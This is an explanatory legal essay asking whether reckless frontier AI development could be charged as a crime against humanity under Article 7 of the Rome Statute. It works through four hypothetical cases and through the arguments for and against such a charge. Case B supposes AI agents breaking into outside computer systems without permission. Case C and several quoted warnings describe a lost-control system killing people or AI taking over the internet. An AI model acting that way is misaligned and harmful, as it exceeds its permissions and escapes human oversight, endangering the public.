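# Could reckless frontier AI development be a crime against humanity under Article 7 of the Rome Statute?

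## What Article 7 says and the four cases used to test it

Crimes against humanity are grave acts, such as murder, enslavement and torture, that people commit as part of a large or organized attack on civilians. The most important definition today is in Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Some critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry charge that companies and governments are committing such a crime against all of humanity when they build AI systems that might cause a global catastrophe. A prosecutor would have to show that this conduct fits Article 7, and opinions differ on whether it does. Some hold that the present text already covers it, above all through the open-ended category of "other inhumane acts". Others argue that the text excludes it and should continue to, and still others favour writing a new crime.

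*International Criminal Law Guidelines* (Lostal Becceril, Hunter and Utmelidze, 2017), a handbook for practitioners, traces the idea of crimes against humanity to 1915, when France, Great Britain and Russia jointly condemned the massacre of Armenians in Turkey. After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal included these crimes to cover what a government does to its own citizens, and the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied the concept later. The tribunals defined the crime differently, and lawyers at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals argued over whether it must have a policy behind it, as the Rome Statute requires.

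### The Court and its reach

The International Criminal Court (the Court) opened in The Hague in 2002. Under the Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), it can try four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Article 25 gives it jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. It cannot try a company or a state, so a complaint about an AI developer must name individuals, such as a chief executive, a head of research or a minister. High office does not protect anyone from prosecution. Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, went on trial on 30 November 2026, and the Court has issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu.

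A case can start when a member state or the United Nations Security Council refers a situation to the Prosecutor, or when the Prosecutor acts on his or her own initiative, using information that anyone may supply. Lawyers call this information a communication. It does not by itself open a case, because the Prosecutor must assess how serious it is and get permission from a panel of judges before investigating.

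The Court generally has jurisdiction only if the conduct occurred on the territory of a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. A non-member can also accept jurisdiction by a special declaration, and the Security Council can in principle refer a situation in any country, but the United States has a veto there. The Court has 125 members and, as Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* notes, the United States is not among them, although many of the leading AI developers are American. An American executive who makes every decision in California is outside the Court's jurisdiction on both territory and nationality. An American who directs research at a laboratory in London is within it, since the United Kingdom is a member, and so is a British citizen working in San Francisco. Article 12 refers only to the state where "the conduct in question occurred", and its wording does not settle whether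 harm felt in a member state is enough when all the decisions were made elsewhere.

Even where the Court has jurisdiction, it is a last resort. Under Article 17, it cannot take a case that a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting, or one that is not grave enough to justify its attention. Libnanews' *CPI* explains that the Court has no police force and relies on national authorities to make arrests.

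The Court's position on Americans weakened further in 2026. On 9 October the US government sanctioned the whole institution, with the stated aim of shielding US nationals from investigation and prosecution. According to *ICC* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), press reports then described proposals by some member countries to meet American demands, including curbs on the Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-members. Such a curb could also put the American in the London laboratory beyond the Court's reach. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger also filed formal withdrawals in June 2026 (Amnesty International, 2026), although a state that leaves remains bound by the obligations it incurred as a member.

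### Article 7 in order

Lostal Becceril and colleagues divide the crime into an underlying act, which is one of those listed in Article 7(1), and contextual elements, the surrounding facts that make the act a crime against humanity. Most of the contextual elements come from the opening words of Article 7(1), which require the accused to have committed the act "as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and "with knowledge of the attack".

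"Widespread" refers to the attack's scale and "systematic" to its organization, and either is enough. "Any" means that the victims' nationality is irrelevant, so a government can commit the crime against its own people. "As part of" requires a link between the accused's act and the larger attack. A man who kills a business rival during a massacre in the next town has committed murder, but he has not committed a crime against humanity unless the killing was part of the massacre.

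The acts listed in Article 7 include murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, unlawful imprisonment, torture, sexual violence, persecution, enforced disappearance and apartheid. Under the Court's definition, extermination, the act that someone who fears AI will kill everybody might look to first, requires actual killing as part of a mass killing of civilians. If the perpetrator kills by inflicting conditions of life, he must have calculated those conditions to destroy part of a population. A developer who hopes that nothing goes wrong has not made that calculation.

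The last entry, 7(1)(k), covers other inhumane acts "of a similar character" to those listed. Such acts must intentionally cause "great suffering, or serious injury to body or to mental or physical health". The drafters left the category open because nobody can list every future cruelty in advance, and the Court's judges have since had to decide how far it extends. The argument about AI centres on this entry because it is open-ended.

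Article 7(2)(a) defines the attack as "a course of conduct involving the multiple commission of acts" listed in 7(1), against civilians, that carries out or furthers "a State or organizational policy to commit such attack". This last clause is the policy requirement. Whether a company can be an "organization" in this sense is disputed and has its own case law.

Under Article 7's definition, an attack is made up of underlying acts. If building a dangerous AI system is not itself an inhumane act, then even a thousand such projects are not an attack, however dangerous they are together. The question of whether a risk can count as harm therefore applies to both the act and the attack.

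### The Elements of Crimes

Besides the Rome Statute, judges at the International Criminal Court use the *Elements of Crimes*, a document adopted by the member states that sets out what a prosecutor must prove for each offence. It helps them interpret the Statute and must be consistent with it. Article 21 lists both among the sources the Court must apply first.

For other inhumane acts the prosecutor must prove five things:

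1. By an inhumane act, the accused inflicted great suffering or seriously injured somebody's body or health.
2. The act resembled one of the other listed acts in its nature and gravity.
3. The accused knew the facts that gave the act this character.
4. The act formed part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.
5. The accused knew that it formed part of such an attack, or intended that it should.

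The first item under 7(1)(k) uses the verb "inflicted", and the item for murder uses "killed". Both describe harm that has already happened to somebody. National criminal law also includes endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, which are complete once someone creates a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. The drafters of the Elements took this approach to the war crime of biological experiments, for which a prosecutor has to show only that the experiment "seriously endangered" the victim's health or integrity. They included nothing similar under 7(1)(k), which counts against reading endangerment into it.

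Unless the Statute provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Recklessness is different because it means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without wanting the harm or being sure it will happen. Under the Elements, however, the accused need not have personally judged the act inhumane, so an executive could not escape liability merely by believing that their work was humane. The accused also need not have known every feature of the attack or the details of the plan behind it.

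Under the Elements, the acts that make up an attack need not be military, so a charge about AI would not require a war. But to have a policy of attack, the state or organization must "actively promote or encourage" an attack on civilians. In exceptional circumstances, a deliberate failure to act can amount to such a policy if it is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. A prosecutor cannot infer the policy solely from a government's inaction, so leaving AI companies unregulated does not by itself prove such a policy.

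Under Article 22, judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The introduction to the elements of Article 7 also requires strict construction and adds that the conduct must be "impermissible under generally applicable international law". This condition poses a difficulty for the charge against AI developers, since no general treaty forbids training a powerful AI model.

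### How the parts fit together in Darfur

The Court recently applied Article 7 in the case of Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, known as Ali Kushayb. He was a senior commander of the Janjaweed, Arab militias that Sudan's security forces armed and supported during the 2003 and 2004 campaign against rebels in Darfur. On 6 October 2025 the Court convicted him on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity (Mishra, 2025, *Darfur*, United Nations). In December the judges sentenced him to 20 years. Sudan was not a member state, but the Court had jurisdiction because the Security Council had referred the situation to it in 2005.

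The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaigning organizations, reports in *Truth, Justice and Dignity* that the judges held Abd-Al-Rahman responsible, together with militia and government forces, for the murder, attempted murder and torture of at least 200 captives at Mukjar and Deleig. They also convicted him of murder, rape, forcible transfer of population and other inhumane acts for the operations at Kodoom and Bindisi.

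Those acts were crimes against humanity because they were part of a wider attack on civilians. Fighters were razing villages and killing and raping civilians across West Darfur, mainly members of the Fur, Masalit and other non-Arab communities, and the judges found these attacks widespread and systematic. The policy behind them was the Sudanese state's "Emergency Plan", which the judges described as the blueprint for the crimes. Abd-Al-Rahman knew of the attacks because he had given the orders and had urged his men to leave nobody alive. If the attack, the policy or his knowledge had not been proved, he could not have been convicted of a crime against humanity, though the killings would still have been murders and might still have been war crimes.

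The Duterte trial shows that a case can depend on the context of the killings even when the deaths are beyond doubt. Philippine law enforcement agencies have acknowledged 6,252 deaths in the crackdown on drugs. According to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026), the defence argues that there was no state-wide policy and that the killings do not meet the threshold for crimes against humanity. It also denies that Duterte can be held responsible for murders allegedly committed by police and armed groups. He has pleaded not guilty, and a verdict is unlikely before 2028. If prosecutors have to argue over policy in a case with thousands of deaths, they would have a much harder argument to make about an AI programme that has not yet hurt anybody.

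### Frontier AI and four cases

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can write, program, do research and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. Critics who call it reckless argue that the heads of several leading companies have publicly acknowledged a risk of human extinction, that nobody has a reliable way to control systems much more capable than people, and that the companies continue anyway, partly to stay ahead of one another. They do not usually claim that developers want a catastrophe. The conduct they describe comes close to the legal meaning of recklessness, but the legal definition also requires the risk to be unjustified. Developers say the risk is justified by the expected benefits or by the danger of leaving the field to less careful rivals. The legal question, which can be asked without settling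 that dispute, is whether anyone has committed a crime under Article 7 if the critics are right about the facts.

The answer depends on the facts. In each of the four hypothetical cases below, the Court has jurisdiction and no national authority is genuinely dealing with the matter.

| Case | What happens | Harm to people | Who aims at civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A company trains a system that its own leaders say could cause human extinction | None | Nobody |
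| B | AI agents from such a programme break into outside computer systems | No deaths; disruption and loss of data | Nobody at the company |
| C | A company loses control of a system | Thousands die | Nobody at the company |
| D | A government uses a company's system to attack civilians | Civilians die or suffer serious injury | The government |

In Case A, the leaders know of the danger and go ahead, and the system turns out to do no damage. This is the purest form of the charge, and the one critics of AI most often have in mind. Unless living under the threat counts as great suffering, there is no victim in the ordinary sense. The Court can convict people of attempts, as it did in the Darfur case, but someone who attempts murder is trying to kill, while the leaders hope that everyone will live.

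In Case B, AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, enter the computers of companies or public bodies without permission, much as happened in real incidents in 2026. The owners suffer a loss, though of a very different kind from murder or torture. The intrusions mainly change the evidence of what the leaders knew. Having seen a small loss of control, the leaders can no longer plausibly describe it as just a theory or claim surprise if it happens again.

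In Case C, the system disables a whole region's electricity and water supply before anyone can stop it, and people die. The objection that a mere risk is not harm no longer applies. However many people die, two difficulties remain. The people in charge did not want the deaths, and Article 7 requires an attack "directed against" civilians under a policy to commit such an attack.

Case D is the closest to Darfur. Officials use the system to pick out members of a minority, whom soldiers then kill. The system works as the officials intend, so loss of human control is not an issue. If the killings are widespread or systematic and follow from the government's policy, the case against the officials resembles ones that courts have already dealt with, and the novelty of the weapon makes little difference. The liability of the company's executives is harder to judge. It depends on what they knew of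 the government's plans when they supplied the system, what they intended by supplying it, and whether they continued to supply it after the killing began.

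## The argument that Article 7 already applies

The case for charging AI developers under the current text of Article 7 rests on the category of other inhumane acts. The main argument is that a company forces people to live in fear when it builds a system its own leaders describe as a possible threat to everyone's life, and that those leaders know it is doing so. If so, a crime has occurred even in Case A, where the system never does any damage.

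No lawyer or campaign appears to have published a version of this argument that works through each element of the crime. The five-step version below is a reconstruction based on calls to prosecute AI executives, which mostly do not address international law, and on a 2026 proposal about the destruction of cities, which uses Article 7 but does not concern AI development.

### Calls to prosecute AI developers

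David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the campaign group Evitable, makes one of the more explicit accusations against AI developers. In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), he argues that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people "constitutes endangerment", that endangerment is a crime, and that prosecuting anyone who builds such systems should be an option. He rejects the excuse that everyone else is doing it. Krueger does not mention the Rome Statute, and endangerment is a concept from national criminal law.

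The philosopher Émile Torres goes further in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 4 September 2026). Torres writes that a sane society would put the chief executives on trial for placing humanity in mortal danger and judge them by their own predictions. Torres compares them to the head of a fertilizer company who announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest him, even though nothing had exploded. This is very close to Case A, but Torres names no offence or court.

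Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, thinks the law is already adequate. In a short post on 16 September, Kayyem (2026) wrote that tools now exist to "criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive", but she did not identify them. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), the economist Dean Baker also favours existing law, and expects US states rather than the federal government to enforce it. Drunk driving is a crime even when nobody is hurt, but Baker asks readers to forget about extinction, and his examples involve actual damage. One is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, which is a smaller version of Case C.

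Protesters have used stronger language. Guido Reichstadter, who helped found the group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco in September 2025. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he demanded that the company stop endangering lives and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain why he believes he has the right to risk them. When Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days, according to UnHerd (2026), he denounced a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". He was making a moral and political accusation, not using "conspiracy" in its legal sense.

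Two writers discuss the Court or its law. One, Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University's law school, proposes in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) that a future treaty limiting AI development should borrow from the Court's methods, including its rules on cooperation between states. He does not claim that building dangerous AI is already an international crime. He concedes that people may reasonably see the Court's existing crimes as far more heinous, and he thinks states are unlikely to agree to bring AI development under an international criminal court.

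Al Manassa's *Nuremberg on the cloud*, an opinion article from May 2026, argues that every crime in Article 7 could now be committed by digital means. Murder, for example, could be committed by hacking a power grid or a hospital while knowing that many people will die. The article lists employees of AI developers among the possible defendants, but it discusses people who carry out or assist attacks, not people who create a risk that they hope to avoid.

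### Crane's proposal on "Mass Destruction"

*Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity*, by Lane, Liniova and colleagues, is the most developed recent attempt to bring new conduct under "other inhumane acts". David Crane's organization, the Global Accountability Network, published it in May 2026. Crane, who was the founding chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes committed in that country's civil war, advised the project and wrote the foreword.

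The proposed crime is the deliberate, large-scale destruction of what civilians need to live: homes, hospitals, schools, water and energy systems, and cultural and religious sites. Crane told Aaryaa Shinge, in *‘When a state decides it can’t win, it begins to punish civilians’*, that he began thinking about it when Russia, unable to win in Ukraine by military means, started destroying civilian infrastructure for no military reason. The paper's two case studies are Russia's campaign in Ukraine and Israel's in Gaza. For Mariupol, Lane and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch and Truth Hounds, who found that by mid-May 2022 the fighting had damaged 93% of the 477 multi-storey buildings in the city centre and all 19 hospital complexes.

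Crane thinks existing crimes don't fully capture such campaigns. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, which a state that wants to punish and exhaust a population may not have. The war crime of extensive destruction focuses on property, while his proposal focuses on the people who have to live in the ruins.

Lane and colleagues propose two routes. Member states could amend the Statute to add Mass Destruction to Article 7 as a twelfth act. The paper prefers this route because it would define the crime clearly, but admits that amendment is slow and politically difficult. Alternatively, a prosecutor could charge the same conduct now under Article 7(1)(k), which covers "other inhumane acts". The paper's model is forced marriage. No statute listed it when prosecutors in Sierra Leone charged it as an inhumane act, and the Special Court's appeal judges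 accepted the charge. That court applied its own statute, but the International Criminal Court reached the same result in 2021, when it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, of forced marriage under Article 7(1)(k).

On either route a prosecutor would have to prove the usual contextual elements, and then:

- that the accused destroyed objects essential to civilians' survival, dignity or security, made them useless, or cut civilians off from them;
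- that the destruction caused, or was intended to cause, great suffering or serious injury on a large scale;
- that the accused intended the destruction or knew that it was virtually certain to follow;
- that military necessity did not justify it.

On the second route, the destruction must also be comparable in gravity to the acts that Article 7 lists. The prosecutor would not have to prove any further purpose, such as a wish to make a region uninhabitable.

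Crane's proposal resembles the charge against AI developers mainly in its method. Both rest on the claim that conduct the drafters did not list is as grave as the conduct they did list, and both use the residual category to avoid waiting for an amendment. Crane also accepts that the perpetrator need not be a state, and gives the example of a rebel force with the capacity to destroy.

The conduct is very different, because Mass Destruction is deliberate and requires destruction that has already happened, even though its second element mentions suffering that was only "intended". A developer who believes there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and hopes to avoid it, neither intends the destruction nor regards it as virtually certain. When Shinge asked about autonomous and AI-driven weapons, Crane described them as tools whose operators must obey the laws of war. That answer fits Case D,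 where a government uses a system against civilians, but it does not help with Case A.

### The argument in five steps

The strongest argument for charging the leaders in Case A combines Crane's method with the critics' accusation.

1. **The residual category exists for acts that the drafters did not foresee.** Crane told Shinge that its value lies in letting a prosecutor respond to circumstances that nobody contemplated when the tribunal was created. In 1998 no company was building a product that its own chief executive called a possible danger to the whole of humanity, so the absence of AI from Article 7 proves little. Nor must there be an earlier conviction for the same conduct. According to Lane and colleagues, the trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that it is enough if the accused could reasonably have foreseen that the conduct would amount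 to an inhumane act.

2. **No war is needed.** The attack need not be military, and the charges against Duterte concern a crackdown on drugs. Even Crane's proposal, which grew out of two wars, allows for Mass Destruction "outside of a conflict". A programme that engineers run from an office in peacetime could therefore qualify.

3. **A private organization can have the necessary policy.** Article 7 refers to a "State or organizational policy", so the drafters had more than governments in mind. The Al Manassa article interprets "organization" as any group with the technical capacity to carry out repeated criminal operations. A frontier AI company has money, a chain of command and written plans. On this view its decision to go on building more capable systems is the policy, each new system is a further act in the course of conduct, and the people who live under the threat are the civilian population.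 If a government finances or directs the work, there may be a State policy as well.

4. **Living under a known threat is itself a serious mental harm.** Since Article 7(1)(k) includes injury to mental health, the victims in Case A would be people who believe, partly because the builders have told them so, that they and their children may be killed, and who suffer severely as a result. Lane and colleagues cite the Court's decisions in the cases of two Congolese commanders, Jean-Pierre Bemba and Bosco Ntaganda, for the principle that grave psychological suffering can be enough.

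5. **The leaders know the danger because they have announced it.** Prosecutors often have to infer what a defendant knew from orders, meetings or the testimony of subordinates. Here they could begin with speeches, essays and a signed statement.

The argument depends most on the claim about mental harm. Nobody in Case A has been hurt in any other way, so if fear does not count as an injury and a risk does not count as a harm, the leaders have committed no inhumane act. The charge then fails regardless of whether a company can be an organization or what its leaders knew.

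The same claim also changes what the prosecutor must prove about intent. If the charge concerned extinction, the leaders could answer that they do not want it and are not sure it will happen, which makes them reckless at most. The Statute's general rule, however, treats a consequence as intended if the accused knows it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could instead charge a present harm, arguing that the leaders know for certain that their work is causing terrible fear now and choose to cause it, whatever happens to humanity in the end.

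The argument's evidence is weaker than its logic. Lane and colleagues cite the Court's decisions without page or paragraph numbers, and they attribute a holding on mental suffering to Bemba's trial judges while their footnote cites a pretrial decision. To show how many people are affected, a prosecutor might start with a poll mentioned in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. But people can hold that opinion without great distress. The case would need witnesses and medical evidence of severe suffering, and proof that the accused's conduct caused it.

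### What the developers have said

In 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year and now runs it, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The Daily Beast has quoted the passage among older warnings by industry leaders.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, issued a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, the signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A signature on a short text is useful to a prosecutor because the signatory can hardly claim that a journalist misquoted him.

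The warnings became more urgent in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* quotes his remark that "building it too fast is reckless". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, replied that "Dario is right". According to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Amodei also warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He used "reckless" in its everyday sense to describe excessive speed, not his own company's work, so he was not admitting to recklessness in the legal sense. His remarks do show that he had considered the danger and thought the pace of development affected it.

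On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. Associated Press' *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026) reported Amodei's warning that, "if managed poorly", AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman described two ways in which progress could go "very badly". The first was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", because it might move too fast for people to follow events or to intervene. The second was that AI could concentrate power unjustly in a few hands, which The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* also reports. These warnings are probably the best evidence of knowledge, because the heads of the companies gave them in person and the speakers, date and audience are beyond dispute.

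A prosecutor could add testimony from former employees. ControlAI, a campaign group, publishes a statement by Steven Adler, who led evaluations of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. He says that the leaders of OpenAI and other companies understand that superintelligence "could literally cause the death of every human on Earth". The percentages quoted in the press are weaker evidence. Torres, for instance, says Amodei put the chance that the technology might kill everyone at 25% and Musk put it at 20%, but gives no date or setting for either estimate, and a court would want the original words.

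A defence lawyer would quote the same speeches and could present them as an effort to reduce the danger. Amodei's warning to the Security Council was conditional, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that both men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing the technology.

The speeches also prove only that the leaders knew a catastrophe was possible. If the harm charged is the fear that people suffer now, the prosecutor must show that the leaders knew about that fear too. Reichstadter's hunger strike would be relevant because he brought his fear to Anthropic's front door and asked its chief executive to answer for it.

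## The argument that Article 7 excludes such conduct for good reason

A lawyer can accept that the leaders in Case A are risking everyone's life and still think that Article 7 rightly excludes them. On this view, states created the category of crimes against humanity to deal with a different evil, judges have no authority to stretch the definition, and other laws would do more to reduce the danger.

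### From Nuremberg to Rome

When Allied lawyers drafted the Nuremberg Charter in 1945, the laws of war protected enemy soldiers and the people of occupied countries, but they did not cover what the German government had done to German Jews. Article 6(c) of the Charter therefore defined crimes against humanity as murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation "and other inhumane acts" against any civilian population, along with persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. It applied whether or not the acts broke the law of the country where they happened.

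The Allies limited the new crime to acts connected with another crime that the tribunal could try, which in practice meant a link to the war. Robert Jackson, the chief American negotiator, was uneasy about a rule that would let outsiders judge how a government treats its own minorities, and acknowledged that the United States sometimes treated its minorities unfairly. The Nuremberg judges applied this limit and declined to treat the persecution of German Jews before September 1939 as a crime against humanity.

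Later lawmakers loosened the link to war, though not steadily. The law the Allies used for further trials in occupied Germany omitted it. The Security Council restored a version of it for the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993. A year later, the Council left it out for the Rwanda tribunal but required that the attack be made on national, political, ethnic, racial or religious grounds.

At the 1998 Rome conference, most delegations wanted crimes against humanity to apply in peacetime, to require no discriminatory motive, and to cover attacks that were widespread *or* systematic. Other delegations feared that this would cover an ordinary crime wave, which is widespread but not organized, and insisted on "widespread *and* systematic". The delegates kept the "or" and, in exchange, defined "attack" to require multiple acts and a policy, as Darryl Robinson, a member of the Canadian delegation, described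 in the *American Journal of International Law* the following year.

Governments that feared an open-ended crime accepted a definition that applies in peacetime because the word "attack" had limits. The policy requirement, which some scholars regard as a mistake, was one of those limits. A prosecutor who stretched "attack" to cover a research programme would keep the definition's reach into peacetime while removing the limits that led those governments to accept it.

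The history also weakens the claim that the drafters failed to foresee a technology that could end civilization, since they had lived with nuclear weapons for half a century. India wanted the Statute to outlaw the use of such weapons, but the conference refused, and the text contains nothing about building or keeping them. That omission reflects the nuclear powers' bargaining strength more than any moral judgement. Still, the delegates knew of man-made dangers on this scale and did not make creating one a crime.

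Governments have also shown little wish to widen the definition since then. They are preparing a separate treaty on preventing and punishing crimes against humanity, and its preparatory committee first met in 2026, as Leila Nadya Sadat and Akila Radhakrishnan reported in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The draft text, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2019, copies the definition in Article 7 almost word for word.

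### Luban's theory of what the crime punishes

*A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004), by the Georgetown legal philosopher David Luban, offers the best-known explanation of why crimes against humanity should exclude a danger to the whole human race. Luban wrote about massacres and persecution, not technology, but his account explains why it would be odd to prosecute AI executives for the same crime.

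Luban begins with Aristotle's idea that human beings are political animals. People need to belong to an organized group to live a decent life, but any group strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to destroy them. He sees a crime against humanity as a failure of politics in which an organized political group turns on people under its control, and he likens it to a cancer.

Several features of the crime follow from this. The perpetrators act as a group, under a policy, and commit the gravest kinds of violence and persecution. They target people for belonging to some population, regardless of what those people have done as individuals, and the victims are typically the group's own subjects or neighbours. Luban's theory also explains why foreigners may punish the crime. Everyone has to live under some political organization and therefore has an interest in stopping such organizations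 from attacking their own people.

The Darfur case fits this closely. The Fur and Masalit villagers were entitled to the protection of the Sudanese state, which armed the militias that killed them. Case D fits too. In Case A, the company does not govern the people it endangers, and its leaders have not singled anyone out, since they, their children and their shareholders would die with everybody else. If the critics are right, the leaders' wrong is to gamble with other people's lives without asking them. That is a different wrong from persecution, though it might be as bad, or worse if one counts the possible deaths.

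Richard Vernon, a political theorist, reached a similar view in 2002. He sees a crime against humanity as an inversion of the state, in which the powers that exist to protect people are used to destroy them.

One objection is that "humanity" can also mean humankind, and someone who risks human extinction wrongs humankind more literally than a warlord does. Luban considers that meaning, but he derives humankind's interest from a danger that exists wherever people live under organized power, not from the number of victims. His theory does not bind judges, however, and Article 7 protects "any" civilian population, with no express requirement that the perpetrator rule it.

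Luban's theory would still cover AI companies in some situations. If a company acquired the concentrated power that Altman warned of at the Security Council and used it to kill or persecute a population, it would be doing what Luban describes, and it would matter much less that the company was not a state.

### Legality and the residual category

The rule of strict construction in Article 22 is based on fairness. People should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, and lawmakers rather than judges should decide what counts as a crime. The rule was particularly important in 1998 because critics of Nuremberg had long complained that the Allies wrote the law after the event and applied it to the losers.

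For most of the acts in Article 7, such as murder, strict construction matters only in borderline cases because their core meaning is clear. It matters far more for "other inhumane acts". The words "of a similar character" require judges to compare new conduct with the listed acts, but Article 22 forbids them to extend a crime by analogy. These rules are compatible only if the new conduct must closely resemble the listed acts.

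The Court's judges have generally read the category of "other inhumane acts" narrowly. In 2008 the pretrial judges in the Katanga case contrasted the Nuremberg Charter, where the category worked as a catch-all, with the Rome Statute, which limits it by the character of the act and the harm the act causes. In 2012 the pretrial judges in a case about violence after Kenya's 2007 election held that the category must be read conservatively and must not be used to expand crimes against humanity uncritically.

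Forced marriage passed this test because it closely resembles the listed crimes. Ongwen's fighters abducted girls and women, held them captive and forced them to live as wives, so a particular man had harmed each victim. To cover Case A, the judges would have to extend the provision from injuring people to exposing them to a risk of injury, or from suffering that a captor inflicts to fear that people feel on hearing about a distant company's work. If they doubted whether the wording covers this, Article 22 would require them to decide for the accused.

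Another problem with treating fear itself as the injury is that people are afraid partly because the companies' leaders have warned them. A chief executive who believed in the danger and kept quiet would therefore be safer from prosecution than one who spoke openly. Supporters of the charge can answer that concealing a lethal danger may itself be an offence, but it would have to be an offence under some other law.

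Another argument for the exclusion is that people should have fair warning of what is criminal. An act can be a crime against humanity even where national law permits it, as the Nuremberg Charter made explicit. But the Nazi officials who relied on German law were defending murder and enslavement, which people everywhere already knew to be wrong and which other countries punished. Training a powerful AI model is a lawful business that many governments encourage. An engineer would find it much harder to foresee that the International Criminal Court might treat it as comparable to torture.

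The residual category of "other inhumane acts" still covers some conduct, as the Ongwen judgment shows. But under the legality argument, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, and much doubt remains about whether Article 7 covers the conduct alleged against AI developers.

### What the Court is able to do

Even if the judges were willing to stretch the text, they would be working in a court that states built to try a handful of people after an atrocity. By the end of 2025, after more than two decades, it had convicted fewer than a dozen people of the crimes in the Statute, and its trials take years. Its yearly budget is roughly €200 million, while the companies whose leaders it would try raise and spend billions.

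The evidence would also be unfamiliar. In the Darfur case, the judges heard witnesses describe what they had seen. In Case A, the judges would have to decide how likely a particular system was to cause a catastrophe, which experts disagree about, and whether the expected benefits justified the risk. The prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt using estimates of the probability of an event that has never happened.

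Prosecution is also a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, because a trial would begin years after the conduct, and after the worst catastrophe there would be no trial. Under Article 77 the Court can imprison a person, fine them and confiscate the proceeds of the crime, but it cannot close a laboratory, order a company to withdraw a model or set a safety standard. If a chief executive were convicted, the board could appoint a new one and continue development.

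Pearce, by contrast, wants an AI treaty to borrow the Court's methods. Such a treaty might cap the computing power that a company may use to train a model. Writers on enforcement usually look to the bodies that police nuclear and chemical weapons, but Pearce points out that those bodies were designed for weapons built by states, while private companies do most AI development. He thinks the Court's history deserves study because the Court is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on someone other than a state.

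Pearce finds two features of the Rome Statute especially useful. The first is complementarity, the principle that the Court acts only as a last resort, which would save a new AI body from having to invent its own division of labour with national authorities. The second is Part 9, which obliges member states to hand over suspects and evidence. A company that broke an AI treaty might have its data centres in one country, its researchers in a second and its headquarters in a third, and investigators would need help from all three. Pearce also worries about a company that does forbidden work in one country and profits from it in another with laxer rules, which no single national regulator could be expected to catch.

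But he does not recommend giving the Court this role, because a treaty on AI would mainly have to bind corporations. He looks instead to the penalties in the European Union's AI Act, under which a company can be fined €35 million for using a prohibited system. His doubt that governments would put AI development under an international criminal court is a political judgement, and a disaster could make them more willing. Even then, the Court's focus on individual defendants would not match the corporate nature of the conduct.

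### A duty on states to regulate

International lawyers are now looking for other ways to respond. On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published an article on how their profession should answer the industry's warnings. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* lists it as *September 12th's Red Alert*.

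A year earlier, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) had made a fuller legal argument, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle in environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and that it covers threats to human existence as well as to nature. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from dangers that others create as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI companies.

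The argument suits the facts of Case A much better than Article 7 does. Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists do not agree on the probability of catastrophe. That disagreement would badly damage a criminal prosecution, but precaution is meant for such situations. Human rights law also more readily covers harm that has not yet happened. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, took the position in General Comment No. 36 (2018) that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The United States has ratified that treaty, so it is bound by this duty even though it is not bound by the Rome Statute.

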